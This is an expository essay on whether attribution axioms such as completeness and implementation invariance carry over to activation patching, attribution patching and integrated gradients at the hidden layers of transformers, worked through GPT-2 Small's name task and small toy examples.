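# Attribution Axioms Applied to Internal Activations

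## Activation patching, attribution patching and the axioms of attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input, for example by giving each pixel a share of an image classifier's score. There are many rules for doing this, they often disagree, and it is hard to check any of them against a right answer. Some researchers therefore write down axioms, which are properties that a sensible rule should have, and work out which rules satisfy them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out the axioms that later work on neural networks still starts from in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

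Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, part by part. Researchers in this field also assign scores, but to components, meaning any internal part whose activation an experimenter can replace, such as an attention head, a single neuron or a learned feature. Activation patching scores a component by replacing its activation and measuring the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from gradients, with much less computation. Reading these scores like an input attribution, where zero means irrelevant and the scores add up to the behaviour, relies on axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues wrote for inputs. Even *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that compares attribution methods axiom by axiom, puts mechanistic interpretability outside its main scope.

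### One head in GPT-2 Small

The usual worked example is a small grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the model the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which it should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". Everything else stays the same, including the grammar and the need for a name at the end, so any difference between the clean and corrupted runs has to do with which name appears twice.

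The experimenter also needs a single number to explain, the patching metric. Here it is the logit difference: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a candidate next word before it turns scores into probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. The corrupted prompt is itself a sentence of this kind with the names exchanged, so "Mary" minus "John" should be about as far below zero there. That puts the total effect, the metric on the clean run minus the metric on the corrupted run, at roughly 7. (On a single pair the two values will be lopsided, because GPT-2 Small has a standing preference for "John" worth about 1 logit by Nanda's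 estimate. A constant preference drops out of the difference.)

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and GPT-2 Small has twelve in each of its twelve layers. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of three "name movers" that Wang and colleagues found. At the last word, it attends to the names and copies the attended name towards the output. To patch this head, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the head's output, then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing the head's output with the stored one and recomputing everything after it. If the logit difference fell from 3.5 to 2.5 (invented numbers), the patch effect would be 1.

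Wang and colleagues ran a narrower version of this test, patching only each head's direct route to the logits, bypassing later heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, so those heads work against the right answer and should have negative scores.

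### The formulas

Write m(x) for the metric on the clean prompt x, and m(x′) for the metric on the corrupted prompt x′. Let c(x) and c(x′) be the activation of component c in the two runs, and let m(x | c ← v) be the metric when the model runs on x with the activation of c set to v and everything downstream recomputed. Activation patching then comes in two directions:

noising effect of c = m(x) − m(x | c ← c(x′))

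denoising effect of c = m(x′ | c ← c(x)) − m(x′)

Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. With these signs, both scores are positive when the clean value raises the metric. Not all published work follows this convention. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses patched minus clean, then averages over prompt pairs and takes the absolute value.

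Noising and denoising can give very different results for the same component, and neither result implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the metric is 1 only when both are 1 (an AND gate), noising either one takes the metric from 1 to 0, but denoising either one has no effect because the other is still 0. If the metric is 1 when at least one of them is 1 (an OR gate), denoising either one raises the metric to 1, but noising either one has no effect because the other is still 1. So noising tests whether the clean value is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

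Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a slope. The gradient ∂m/∂c lists how fast the metric changes with each number in the activation of c, with all later layers free to respond. The estimate multiplies each entry by the distance that the patch would move that number, and adds up the products:

estimated noising effect = (c(x) − c(x′)) · ∂m/∂c, with the gradient from the clean run

estimated denoising effect = (c(x) − c(x′)) · ∂m/∂c, with the gradient from the corrupted run

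This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the patch effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) scales the patch by a number t, where t = 0 is the unpatched run and t = 1 is the full patch. Activation patching measures the change in the metric from t = 0 to t = 1, while attribution patching estimates it by taking the slope at t = 0 and assuming the slope stays constant. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines attribution patching's error as the difference between the two results, which can be large where the metric is nonlinear in t.

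Attribution patching is faster than activation patching, which needs a forward pass (one complete run of the model) for every component. Attribution patching scores all components together using two forward passes and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. Nanda works out the saving for GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family with 48 layers, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, some 30,000 times less. Patching neurons one by one is even less practical, since Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, like Kramár and colleagues, recommends using attribution patching as a filter and then checking the highest-scoring components with activation patching.

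### An older score with a new input

The attribution patching formula predates its use on language models. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) multiplied the gradient of an image classifier's output by the input, pixel by pixel, and pointed out that the product approximates to first order how the output would change if the input were set to zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) made the implicit baseline explicit. Gradient times input is gradient times (input minus baseline) with a baseline of all zeros.

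To get from there to attribution patching, cut the network in two. Let h be the lower part, which turns a prompt into the activations of some layer, and let g be the upper part, which turns those activations into the metric, so that m(x) = g(h(x)). Treat g as the whole model. Its input is h(x), and if the baseline is h(x′), then gradient times (input minus baseline) reads

(h(x) − h(x′)) · ∂g/∂h, with the gradient at h(x)

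and that is attribution patching in the noising direction. The corrupted run does the job that a black image does for a picture classifier. The denoising direction, which Nanda's write-up concentrates on, differs only in taking the gradient at the baseline end. Shrikumar and colleagues even obtained their internal reference values the same way, by running a reference input through the network and recording every neuron. Nanda also describes a variant with no corrupted prompt, in which each attention weight is multiplied by its own gradient. That is the 2016 score unchanged, with attention weights for pixels.

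So results about gradient times input, both good and bad, also apply to attribution patching on the upper part of a network. This is the main reason to take the input-level axioms seriously here.

### The axioms for inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function F of n input variables, an actual input x and a baseline x′. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each variable. Their axioms are as follows.

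- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). This ties the size and sign of each number to a quantity that the model actually outputs, so that an attribution of 0.3 can mean 0.3 of the change.
- Sensitivity, or sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ in one variable only and F(x) differs from F(x′), that variable gets a non-zero attribution. The purpose is to stop a method from overlooking the sole cause of a change.
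- Dummy, or sensitivity(b): if F does not depend on a variable at all, that variable gets zero. It keeps credit away from bystanders.
- Linearity: the attributions for aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂. An average of several models then gets the average of their attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Training can settle on different weights for one and the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues did not want explanations to vary with that accident.
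- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions. Variables that play the same role should get the same credit.

Linearity carries over to patching. For fixed prompts and a fixed component, every score above is either a difference between two values of the metric or a gradient of the metric, so the score for a weighted sum of metrics is the same weighted sum of their scores. The patch effect of head 9.9 on the logit difference is therefore exactly its effect on the "Mary" logit minus its effect on the "John" logit. Nanda warns that a denoising patch can move the logit difference either by supporting the clean answer or merely by damaging the corrupted one, and computing the two effects separately helps to tell these cases apart. Linearity fails if the scores use absolute values, as those of Kramár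 and colleagues do. It also gives no such split for the probability of "Mary", which is not a weighted sum of logits. Linearity in the metric is different from the assumption that the metric is linear in the activation, which attribution patching makes and activation patching does not.

Completeness implies sensitivity only for methods that give zero attribution to unchanged variables. If only one variable changes, such a method must attribute the whole change in output to it. Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication without this condition. Take F = x₁x₂ with x = (1, 1) and x′ = (1, 0), so that only the second variable changes and F goes from 0 to 1. The attribution (1, 0) sums to 1 and so satisfies completeness, but it gives zero to the second variable, which caused the change. Sarpong and Commey list the missing condition as an axiom called missingness, but they also derive sensitivity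 from completeness without using it. Both forms of patching meet the condition automatically, since overwriting an activation with an identical one does nothing and a difference of zero times any gradient is zero. In the John and Mary example, both therefore give zero to every component at every position before the second name, where the two runs are still identical.

### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

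Two methods come up whenever the axioms do. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts gradient times input, which uses a single derivative at the actual input, with integrated gradients, which uses the average derivative over the whole line from x′ to x. Completeness follows from elementary calculus. Summed over i, the terms under the integral are the rate at which F changes as α grows, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change F(x) − F(x′). By the same argument, any other path between the two points also gives a complete attribution, and these attribution methods are called path methods.

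The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in the set S take part. Player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The last bracket is what i adds on joining S. The weight in front is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the n players arrive in random order, so the Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival. For attribution, a variable that has "arrived" has its actual value and a variable that has not has its baseline value. Game theorists call completeness efficiency.

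For F = x₁x₂ with x = (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the gradient with respect to x₁ is α, which averages ½, and x₂ likewise gets ½. In the Shapley calculation, the first variable changed from its baseline value to its input value adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each averages ½ over the two orderings. The two methods differ on other functions. Sarpong and Commey use the same product to show how much attributions depend on the baseline. Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients result to (0, 1), although the model and input stay the same.

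The 2017 paper also claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only symmetric one among them. The first claim does not hold as stated, and there are also counterexamples to the proof of the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add an axiom that no attribution may be negative if no variable lowers F on its way from baseline to input. They then show that the methods satisfying the axioms are averages over monotone paths, a family that includes the Shapley value. To single out integrated gradients among methods with one monotone path, they use symmetry and invariance under shifting and stretching the variables. More than one method satisfies the axioms, so satisfying them does not make a score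 the correct one.

### Why the move inward is not automatic

When the components are all parts of a single layer, splitting the network into h and g lets every axiom except implementation invariance apply literally, with g as F and the activations as its variables. But people who score components want all the layers in one list, and the variables in that list no longer behave like inputs.

Head 10.0 is computed in part from what head 9.9 wrote, whereas one pixel is not computed from another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequence with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the clean head's output, so the neuron's score includes the head's.

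The dependence also makes it unclear which function the axioms are about. Zhang and colleagues define F(t₁, …, tₙ) as the metric when each component i has tᵢ times its clean-to-corrupted difference added to its activation and later layers recompute. F(1, …, 1) need not equal the metric in the corrupted run. Suppose the second of two components copies the first and the metric is the second component's activation, with both activations at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. When both t's are 1, the first component drops to 0, and the second follows it to 0 and then has its own −1 added, so the metric is −1 instead of 0. This isn't a problem for Zhang and colleagues, who want the effect of one component at a time. But completeness refers to two endpoints, and here one of them doesn't match the corrupted run. Overwriting activations instead of adding to them makes F(1, …, 1) match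 the corrupted run, but then the first component no longer influences anything once the experimenter has set the second.

The experimenter must also choose what to count as a component. An image is already divided into pixels, but a transformer can be divided into layers, heads, neurons, learned features or the connections between any of these. Nanda also distinguishes splitting a single activation into its separate numbers from splitting it into a sum of vectors of the same length. The choice affects the scores and can determine whether a head appears to matter. Let a head's output be two numbers, u and v, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the metric be u − v. Patching the whole head has no effect, but noising u alone gives an effect of 1, and noising v alone gives −1.

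Suppose also that u equals v on every possible prompt. Then the metric is 0 on every prompt, but patching u alone still changes it, because the patch creates a state, u = 0 with v = 1, that no prompt produces. The dummy axiom gives zero to a variable on which the function "does not depend", so whether u is a dummy varies with the set of activations we admit. The metric depends on u if we admit every combination of u and v, but not if we admit only those that prompts can produce.

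Kramár and colleagues restrict patches to values that occur on some prompt, which excludes setting a component to zero or to its average. But putting a real value from one run among real values from another can still create a combination that never occurred in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about applying the Shapley value to inputs, because half-and-half mixtures of image and baseline don't resemble the training data. Integrated gradients on activations adds to the problem by also using all the points between the two activations. Heimersheim and Nanda think that patches between similar prompts disturb the model less than ablations do. That seems right, but the difference is one of degree.

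Implementation invariance is the hardest of the axioms to apply to internal activations. For input attributions, it can hold by definition. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats it as a given because its attributions take only the mathematical function as their argument. But the function from prompts to logits contains no heads or neurons, so a score for head 9.9 can't be defined without referring to the implementation.

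### Completeness of scores and completeness of circuits

"Completeness" also has a second meaning, which applies to circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who found a circuit of 26 heads for the John and Mary task, call a circuit complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. They call it faithful, a weaker requirement, if it can perform the task as well as the whole model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) stresses that a faithful circuit may still lack important components, including ones that reduce performance. A well-known example is the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, heads that take over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. A circuit without them can do the task but is incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in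 Language Models* (2025) tests for such omissions by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how well the rest performs.

Circuit completeness depends on which components are in a set, while the completeness axiom depends on the scores assigned to components, so either can hold without the other. For example, the entire residual stream at one layer (the running vectors at all positions that every later layer reads from) can be treated as a single component. Patching it reproduces the other run's output exactly, so its one score equals the total effect and satisfies the axiom, but gives no information about which heads the model uses. Conversely, a list of all the heads the model uses is a complete circuit regardless of what their scores add up to.

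## Completeness and whether component scores add up

If component scores satisfied completeness, a researcher could add them up in the John and Mary example, get the total effect of about 7, and say what share of it belongs to head 9.9. Patch effects do not generally add up this way, however accurately they are measured. Components sometimes interact, so changing two of them together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. One component may also feed another, in which case the sum counts the same influence twice.

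### Interaction within a layer

Suppose units a and b are in the same layer and neither takes the other as input. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The metric is either their sum or one of the AND and OR gates from earlier, written here as formulas so that they have gradients.

| Metric | Total effect | Noising scores (a, b) | Denoising scores (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: a + b | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
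| AND: ab | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| OR: a + b − ab | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

For a + b, every score is 1 and the scores add up to the total effect. For AND, the noising scores sum to 2, twice the total effect, and the denoising scores sum to 0. For OR, these two sums are swapped.

Attribution patching gives exactly the numbers in the table. With b fixed, each metric is linear in a, so its slope is constant. For AND, the slope is b, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The wrong sums therefore don't come from approximation error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction to bring each estimate closer to its patch effect, but that can't help here because the two are already equal.

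The discrepancy equals the interaction of a and b, which is the effect of noising both minus the sum of their separate noising effects. It is 0 for a + b, −1 for AND and +1 for OR. Under denoising, the interaction has the same size and the opposite sign, so averaging the two directions gives each unit a score of ½ for either gate. These scores sum to the total effect of 1 and are also the Shapley values. Averaging can fail with three units. If the metric is abc, each unit has a noising score of 1 and a denoising score of 0, so the averages sum to 1.5 while the total effect is 1.

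Patching units one after another, without undoing earlier patches, also gives effects that always sum to the total, but each unit's share depends on the order. In the OR gate, noising a and then b produces an effect of 0 for a and 1 for b. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows this order dependence in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. The greedy search tested there discards an input for good if removing it changes little. Under noising, it found only one input of the OR gate, and which one depended on the search order, while gradient scores found neither.

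How much does interaction matter in a real model? Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured it on GPT-2 Small's name task by setting the outputs of heads to zero, with these reductions in an original logit difference of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
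| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects are nearly additive. Removing the groups separately has effects of 0.28 and 0.30, while removing both has an effect of 1.30, so more than half of the joint effect appears only when both groups are gone, roughly as in an OR gate. Random sets of the same size were approximately additive, so one can't assume that every group of heads interacts this strongly. The interaction is also not purely within a layer, because the eleven heads are in several layers and the backups respond to the loss of the name movers.

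Gong and colleagues also write the joint effect of any set as a sum of interaction terms, one for every non-empty subset. The separate effects are the terms for subsets with one member. Eleven heads have 2,047 terms, and patching the heads one at a time measures eleven of them.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* looked for gates among the edges of GPT-2 Small (the connections from one component to another). It classed an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, an OR gate if only denoising found it, and a sum if both did. With greedy search, the three kinds were about equally common, but the sums contributed most to the output. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. I would not rely heavily on the proportions, because the classification depends on how many edges each search keeps.

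### Counting in series

Component scores can fail to sum to the total effect even when components don't interact. Suppose L nodes form a chain in which each copies the one before, with values of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the metric is the value of the last node. Noising any node sends a 0 through the rest of the chain, so every node has an effect of 1 and the scores sum to L, while the total effect is 1. Denoising and attribution patching give the same scores because the chain and the metric are linear.

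Patch effects also fail to add up to the total effect in the residual stream of a transformer. In GPT-2 Small, patching the whole stream at the start of any one of the twelve layers produces the total effect, so the twelve patch effects sum to twelve times that amount. Each score correctly measures the effect of its own patch, but their sum does not measure the total effect.

We could instead divide the credit along the chain and give each node 1/L. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object to dividing credit this way among input features that influence one another. A feature would lose importance just because the analyst had also listed the features it affects. In the chain, describing the same computation with twice as many nodes would halve every score.

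### Which sets of components can add up

A better remedy is to choose a cut, which is a set of components or edges that every route from input to output crosses exactly once. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg define one by dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups, D and F, with the inputs in D and the output in F. The edges from D to F form the cut, and no edge may lead back from F to D, since a route could then cross more than once.

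Completeness makes sense only on a cut, a set of units that every route from input to output crosses exactly once. If a route avoids the set, clean information still travels along it when every member takes its corrupted value, so the metric need not reach its corrupted value. If a route crosses the set twice, patching the earlier member also changes the later one, and the sum counts that part of the effect twice. On a cut, the members together determine the output and none feeds another, so the metric is a function of their values that runs from m(x′) to m(x), as the axiom assumes. A method can still violate completeness on a cut. The units of the AND gate form one, for example, and patching them gives scores with the wrong sum.

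Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, denoising has to restore only a cross-section of the circuit to recover the answer. This cross-section consists of the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron. Noising, however, has to leave three paths clean.

A network has many cuts, and different cuts can give very different lists of scores. *Shapley Flow* uses the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. The season gets no credit on the cut next to the model, because the model does not use it directly, but gets all the credit on the cut next to the source of the causal graph, because it determines everything else. Both lists can sum to the same total. The *Shapley Flow* method scores edges so that the scores on every cut sum to the total effect,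 and an edge in two cuts has the same score in both.

### The residual stream goes around each layer

Let a be the value entering a layer, let the layer compute b = a, and let the output be a + b. This is a simple residual connection, in which one copy of a goes through the layer and another goes around it. Suppose a is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The outputs are then 2 and 0, respectively, so the total effect is 2.

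Noising a also changes b, so a's effect is 2. Noising b alone leaves the direct copy of a in place, so b's effect is 1. The node effects sum to 3. In place of node a, we can measure the skip edge, which carries a directly to the output. Noising only that edge leaves b at 1 and has an effect of 1. The skip edge and b form a cut, and their effects sum to 2.

Adding the effects of nodes in series can also make the sum too small. In Heimersheim and Nanda's account of backup heads, a backup restores about 0.7 of what the original head contributed. Suppose a is the original head, the backup computes b = 0.7(1 − a), and the output is still a + b. The clean output is 1 and the corrupted output is 0.7, so the total effect is 0.3. Noising a has an effect of 0.3, and noising b alone has an effect of −0.7, because it switches on the backup while the original head is still working. The node effects sum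 to −0.4, which has the wrong sign. The skip edge from a to the output has an effect of 1 and the path through b has an effect of −0.7, which sum to the correct total of 0.3.

A cut at the heads of one layer in GPT-2 Small consists of the outputs of all twelve heads at every position, together with the skip edge that carries the incoming residual stream around them. The layer's heads and MLP (its block of neurons) are not a cut on their own, because the residual stream bypasses them. If we gave all of them their corrupted values, later layers would still read what earlier layers had written to the stream. In layer 11, for example, the skip edge carries the output of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which are not components of that layer. Scoring both the heads and the MLP also involves some counting in series, since the MLP in GPT-2 reads the stream after the heads have written to it.

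In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extend integrated gradients to hidden neurons and state a completeness property: the scores in "any single hidden layer" sum to the total effect. Their proof applies the chain rule through the neurons of that layer, which works only if every path from input to output passes through them. In a transformer, the skip connection bypasses the layer, so the sum has to include it as well.

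### A cut that includes every head

Researchers usually want one list of all the heads and MLPs, and one cut provides this. The final residual stream is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so the direct edges from these to the final stream form a cut. An edge's score is the dot product of the component's output with the direction that separates the two answers. This is the component's direct contribution to the logit difference, excluding its effects through later components.

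*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much this dot product changes between conditions and adds up the changes for sets of heads. It doesn't assume that the sums decompose the effect of a real intervention, because downstream interactions and the final normalisation can be nonlinear. The normalisation is LayerNorm, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) breaks into a fixed linear map, a division by the standard deviation of the stream's entries, and a constant shift. Within one run, the contributions sum to the logit difference, up to a constant, if we divide them all by the same standard deviation. Subtracting the corrupted contributions from the clean ones gives a list that sums exactly to the total effect. However, this complete list can give a non-zero score to a component that wrote the same vector in both runs, if the standard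 deviation differs between the runs.

Direct contributions also measure something different from patching. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), compares the two on 64 attention and MLP outputs. In one example from a model called Skywork, the largest direct contribution was 5.60, from the last layer's MLP, while the largest patch effect was 30.31, from the first layer's MLP. The rank correlation between the sizes of the two scores averaged −0.26 for Skywork. An early component can have a small direct contribution and a large patch effect if it acts through later layers. The late MLPs with the largest direct contributions had patch effects near zero, perhaps because their outputs were much the same in both runs.

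### What attribution patching guarantees

Attribution patching does add up exactly in some cases, as Nanda points out. The score of a head is the sum of the scores of its individual numbers, or of its scores at each position, because the formula is a dot product. The score of an attention layer is likewise the sum of the scores of its heads. The output of the layer is the sum of the heads' outputs, so they all share one gradient g, and

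(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂) · g = Δ₁ · g + Δ₂ · g + … + Δ₁₂ · g

where Δᵢ is the clean output of head i minus its corrupted output. Activation patching has no such guarantee. Noising both inputs of the AND gate together has an effect of 1, while noising them separately gives 1 and 1.

Nanda warns that adding scores does not work for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8. The gradient at the layer 7 head already includes its influence through layer 8. In the residual example, the gradient at a is 2, of which 1 comes through b. Adding the score of b counts that 1 again and gives a total of 3, but patching a and b together has an effect of 2.

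On a cut, attribution patching scores sum to the first-order estimate of the total effect, which can be far from the true effect. For the AND gate, the estimate is 2 with gradients from the clean run and 0 with gradients from the corrupted run, while the true effect is 1. The estimate can also vary between cuts. Suppose x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the next node computes h = x², and the metric is h. With gradients from the clean run, the estimate is 2 at x, where the slope is 2, and 1 at h, where the slope is 1.

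Attribution patching can be inaccurate even near the output, where less of the network remains to be approximated. Nanda expected it to be nearly perfect for the residual stream near the final layer, but found that LayerNorm makes it inaccurate. Suppose the stream is (1, 1) in the clean run and (1, −1) in the corrupted run, and the metric is the second number after a simplified LayerNorm that divides the stream by its length. The metric is about −0.71 in the corrupted run and 0.71 in the clean run, so the total effect is about 1.41. The slope with respect to the second number is about 0.35 in both runs, and the distance is 2, so attribution patching estimates 0.71, half of the total effect. The estimate is the same size for noising and denoising, so averaging them doesn't recover the missing half.

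Nanda suggests treating the normalisation factor as a constant when computing gradients, though he thinks this is justified only if the model doesn't use LayerNorm to do meaningful computation. With the factor held constant, the slope in this example becomes 0.71 and the estimate is exactly right, because the stream has the same length in both runs. Relevance patching makes a larger change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as replacing the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from one layer to the next. That addresses the disagreement between cuts, but individual scores can still differ from the patch effects even when their sum is conserved.

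### Baselines have to agree between layers

A total effect is always relative to a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, completeness requires its scores to sum to 5, but the dummy axiom gives every variable a score of zero.

So far the baseline has been the corrupted run. Researchers also replace activations with zero, or with their average over a dataset, and with these baselines the total effect can differ between layers. Suppose a unit u feeds a unit w through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals ½ at zero, and the metric is w. If u is large in the clean run, w is close to 1. Setting u to zero lowers the metric to ½, a total effect of about ½, while setting w to zero lowers it to 0, a total effect of about 1. Complete scores for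 the two layers would therefore have to sum to different amounts.

Averages have the same problem, because the average of a function's outputs generally differs from the function's output at the average input. Let u be 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and let w = u². The average of u is 0 and the average of w is 1. On a prompt where u is 1, replacing u with its average lowers w from 1 to 0, while replacing w with its average leaves it at 1.

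Activations from a single corrupted run are consistent with each other because the model computes each layer's values from the corrupted values before them. Setting all the members of a cut to these values therefore gives the same corrupted metric, whichever cut is used. This also holds when the corrupted run comes from adding random noise to the embeddings of the clean prompt, even though no real prompt would produce those activations.

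With several corrupted prompts, it is safe to score the components against each prompt separately and then average the scores. If the scoring method is complete, the averaged scores on every cut sum to the clean metric minus the average corrupted metric. In the example with w = u², the total effect is zero at both u and w, whether the corrupted prompt has u = 1 or u = −1. Averaging the activations first would make the totals at u and w disagree again.

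## Integrated gradients at hidden layers

Attribution patching scores can fail to add up to the total effect even on a cut, because each score uses the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients uses the gradient along a path instead. In the LayerNorm example, attribution patching gave 0.71, while the total effect was 1.41. Moving the second number gradually from −1 to 1 and adding up the slope times the step size at each step gives the full 1.41.

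At a hidden layer, though, it isn't obvious what to vary. An experimenter can vary the prompt and let the activations follow, vary all the activations of a layer directly, or vary one component and hold the others fixed. Researchers have called all three methods integrated gradients, but the methods give different scores.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues interpolate the input. Nothing lies halfway between two words, so in a language model they have to interpolate the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. In the John and Mary example, the embedding at the second name moves in a straight line from "Mary" to "John", and every other position stays fixed. The embeddings at stage α are x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), so α = 0 is the corrupted run and α = 1 is the clean run.

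Integrated gradients gives each number xᵢ in the embeddings a score IGᵢ, which is xᵢ − xᵢ′ times the average of ∂m/∂xᵢ along this line. Now take a cut whose members are the hidden units y₁, y₂ and so on. The input affects the metric only through these units, so the chain rule gives

∂m/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂m/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ

Substituting this for ∂m/∂xᵢ splits IGᵢ into one term for each hidden unit, with all derivatives taken at x(α):

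Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

Dhamdhere and colleagues call Cᵢⱼ the conductance of unit j for input i. These values form a table with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit on a cut. Each row sums to that input's integrated gradients score, and each column sums to that unit's total conductance, which is its importance score. The row totals sum to the total effect, m(x) − m(x′), because integrated gradients is complete. The column totals add up the same entries, so the units' total conductances also sum to the total effect.

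The table can also show which inputs a unit's score comes from. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* sums each column's entries over one region of an image to find the units through which that region affects the output. With a prompt, the region could be one word. In the John and Mary example, only the rows for the second name have nonzero entries.

In a transformer layer, the skip edge has its own columns. Conductance does not correct for counting in series, so each of the L copying nodes in the chain still scores 1.

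### The path through the hidden layer

The formula for Cᵢⱼ requires the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Computing these derivatives was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that total conductance can be computed without them.

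Their proof starts from the column total,

Cⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

On a straight line, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the rate dxᵢ/dα at which input i moves. Moving the sum inside the integral gives

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂yⱼ · [ Σᵢ ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα ] dα

By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which yⱼ itself moves, so

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂yⱼ · dyⱼ/dα dα

The inputs no longer appear, and this is now the formula for a path method with the hidden activations as its variables. The path consists of the activations the model computes as the embeddings move in a straight line from corrupted to clean, but the path itself is usually curved.

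To compute the score, divide the line into n steps and let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the point k/n of the way along:

Cⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂m/∂yⱼ at x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [ yⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − yⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ]

Shrikumar and colleagues call this neuron integrated gradients. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which cover every unit in every layer. For a component whose activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the product becomes a dot product.

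For example, let the input x be 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The hidden layer has two units, h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the metric is h₁h₂, so the total effect is 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the hidden layer follows the curve (x, x²).

- The gradient with respect to h₁ is h₂ = α², and h₁ moves at rate 1. The conductance of h₁ is the integral of α², which is 1/3.
- The gradient with respect to h₂ is h₁ = α, and h₂ moves at rate 2α. The conductance of h₂ is the integral of 2α², which is 2/3.

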